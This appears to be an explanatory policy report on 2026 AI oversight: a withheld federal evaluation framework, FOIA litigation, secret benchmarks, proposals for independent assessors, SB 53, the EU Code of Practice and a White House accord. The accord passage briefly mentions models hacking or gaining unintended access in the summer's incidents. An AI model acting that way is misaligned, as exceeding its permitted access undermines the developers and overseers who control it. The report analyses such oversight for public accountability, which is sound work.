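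Officials said they finished the framework on schedule, by 1 August, but CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that they gave no details about its contents. On 4 August they invited companies to a meeting about it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, and that companies that hadn't been briefed might have to decide whether to take part without having seen it.

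Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's reasons. The group accepts that someone should test advanced models rigorously, but argues that the executive branch is choosing, without any published rules, which companies can release products and which customers get them first.

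The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), published on a small news site, describes the government's index of the records. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. In another 28 records, nearly all emails, the government tells AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model. The earliest of these is dated 25 June, so officials were apparently clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework.

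### How much needs to be secret?

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the order but explains that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Secrecy also makes it less likely that models have trained on the test questions, and publishing a realistic cyber test could release working attacks on software people still use.

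These reasons apply most strongly to the questions. They apply less to the threshold, although an adversary might learn something about the government's worries from an exact figure. They are weakest for the procedure, meaning who runs the tests, how a developer can dispute a result, and how many models officials have assessed. The government says that releasing the withheld material could cause "grave damage to national security", but outsiders cannot judge whether that is true of all seven pages of the framework.

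Hickok's main complaint is about oversight. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Companies that take part will presumably learn their own results, but researchers won't know where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, no outside expert can catch it. Benchmarks can easily contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, for example, had faulty tests, but outsiders could at least read its questions.

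The objection mostly holds. The NSA shares the work of setting the standard with the Treasury and CISA, so the roles aren't completely combined, but the NSA's director makes the final decision, and all three agencies belong to the same administration.

Liu proposes a remedy that would keep the questions secret. The Defense Department would appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and experience with both AI and cybersecurity. Agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

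This would be a clear improvement, because a second group of experts could look for faulty tasks and check that similar models get similar decisions. It would take extra time and money, though Liu considers both manageable. The centres don't depend on money from the AI companies they would assess, but several depend on the Defense Department, as does the NSA. Those centres might therefore find a technical error quickly but be slower to say publicly that the agency had ignored it. A short unclassified report to Congress would help, and could give the number of models tested and disputed without revealing any questions.

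### What developers must do, and what they have promised

The rules and promises that now apply to developers differ in how far they reach the choice of threats.

| Arrangement | Status | Does it cover the choice of threats? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | Hardly: the developer must follow its own framework |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is law; signing the Code is voluntary | Partly: the Code names four risks |
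| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | No: the order covers only cyber capabilities |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Apparently only in broad terms: it mentions cyber, biological and chemical threats |

Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. This gives outside readers more power, because a broken promise may now be illegal. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, since it is harder to establish a violation when the framework leaves out a threat or uses phrases like "we may consider".

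In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice must give their frameworks to the EU AI Office. Because the Code lists four risks, the office can check the choice of threats, at least at the level of broad categories, by asking a company what it did about each one. If a company's documents aren't enough, the AI Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Few other outsiders can both review documents and test a model without the developer's consent.

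Unlike the June order, the White House accord of 29 September 2026 includes outside auditors. Six technology companies signed the one-page accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promises controls that monitor its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access, the kind of behaviour seen in the summer's incidents. An internal team makes sure the controls work. The companies also promised to use independent external auditors and to set up an independent committee to oversee the teams.

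By early December the companies had added dates to their plans. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), an article on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that they intend to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and that the committee is supposed to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether they are following the accord. President Trump has called the accord morally binding, but AP reported in November that his administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance.

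Most of the audit checks the company's process. An auditor could confirm that a company has a monitoring system and a team to run it, and focus on whether the system detects what it should. A company could still pass if it monitors the named areas but has a poor list of threats within them. Auditors could catch this if their contracts entitled them to see the threat profiles and the reasons for choosing them.

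An audit's independence also depends on who hires the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. At present, a company can limit what an assessor sees, as OpenAI did when it restricted its outside investigators to one week of the Hugging Face incident. It can also choose a different assessor next time. An auditor who depends on repeat business therefore has a reason to avoid awkward questions, such as which threats the company decided not to test.

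The federal government could still impose compulsory rules. The Congressional Research Service mentions two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill in Congress, would require evaluations before some models are released, and a second bill, still in draft, would cover security testing of the most advanced models. The president's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, has 120 days to report on subjects that include standards for advanced models. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's reported charter also proposes examining whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a duty would give auditors a record of incidents that developers couldn't choose to withhold from the government.
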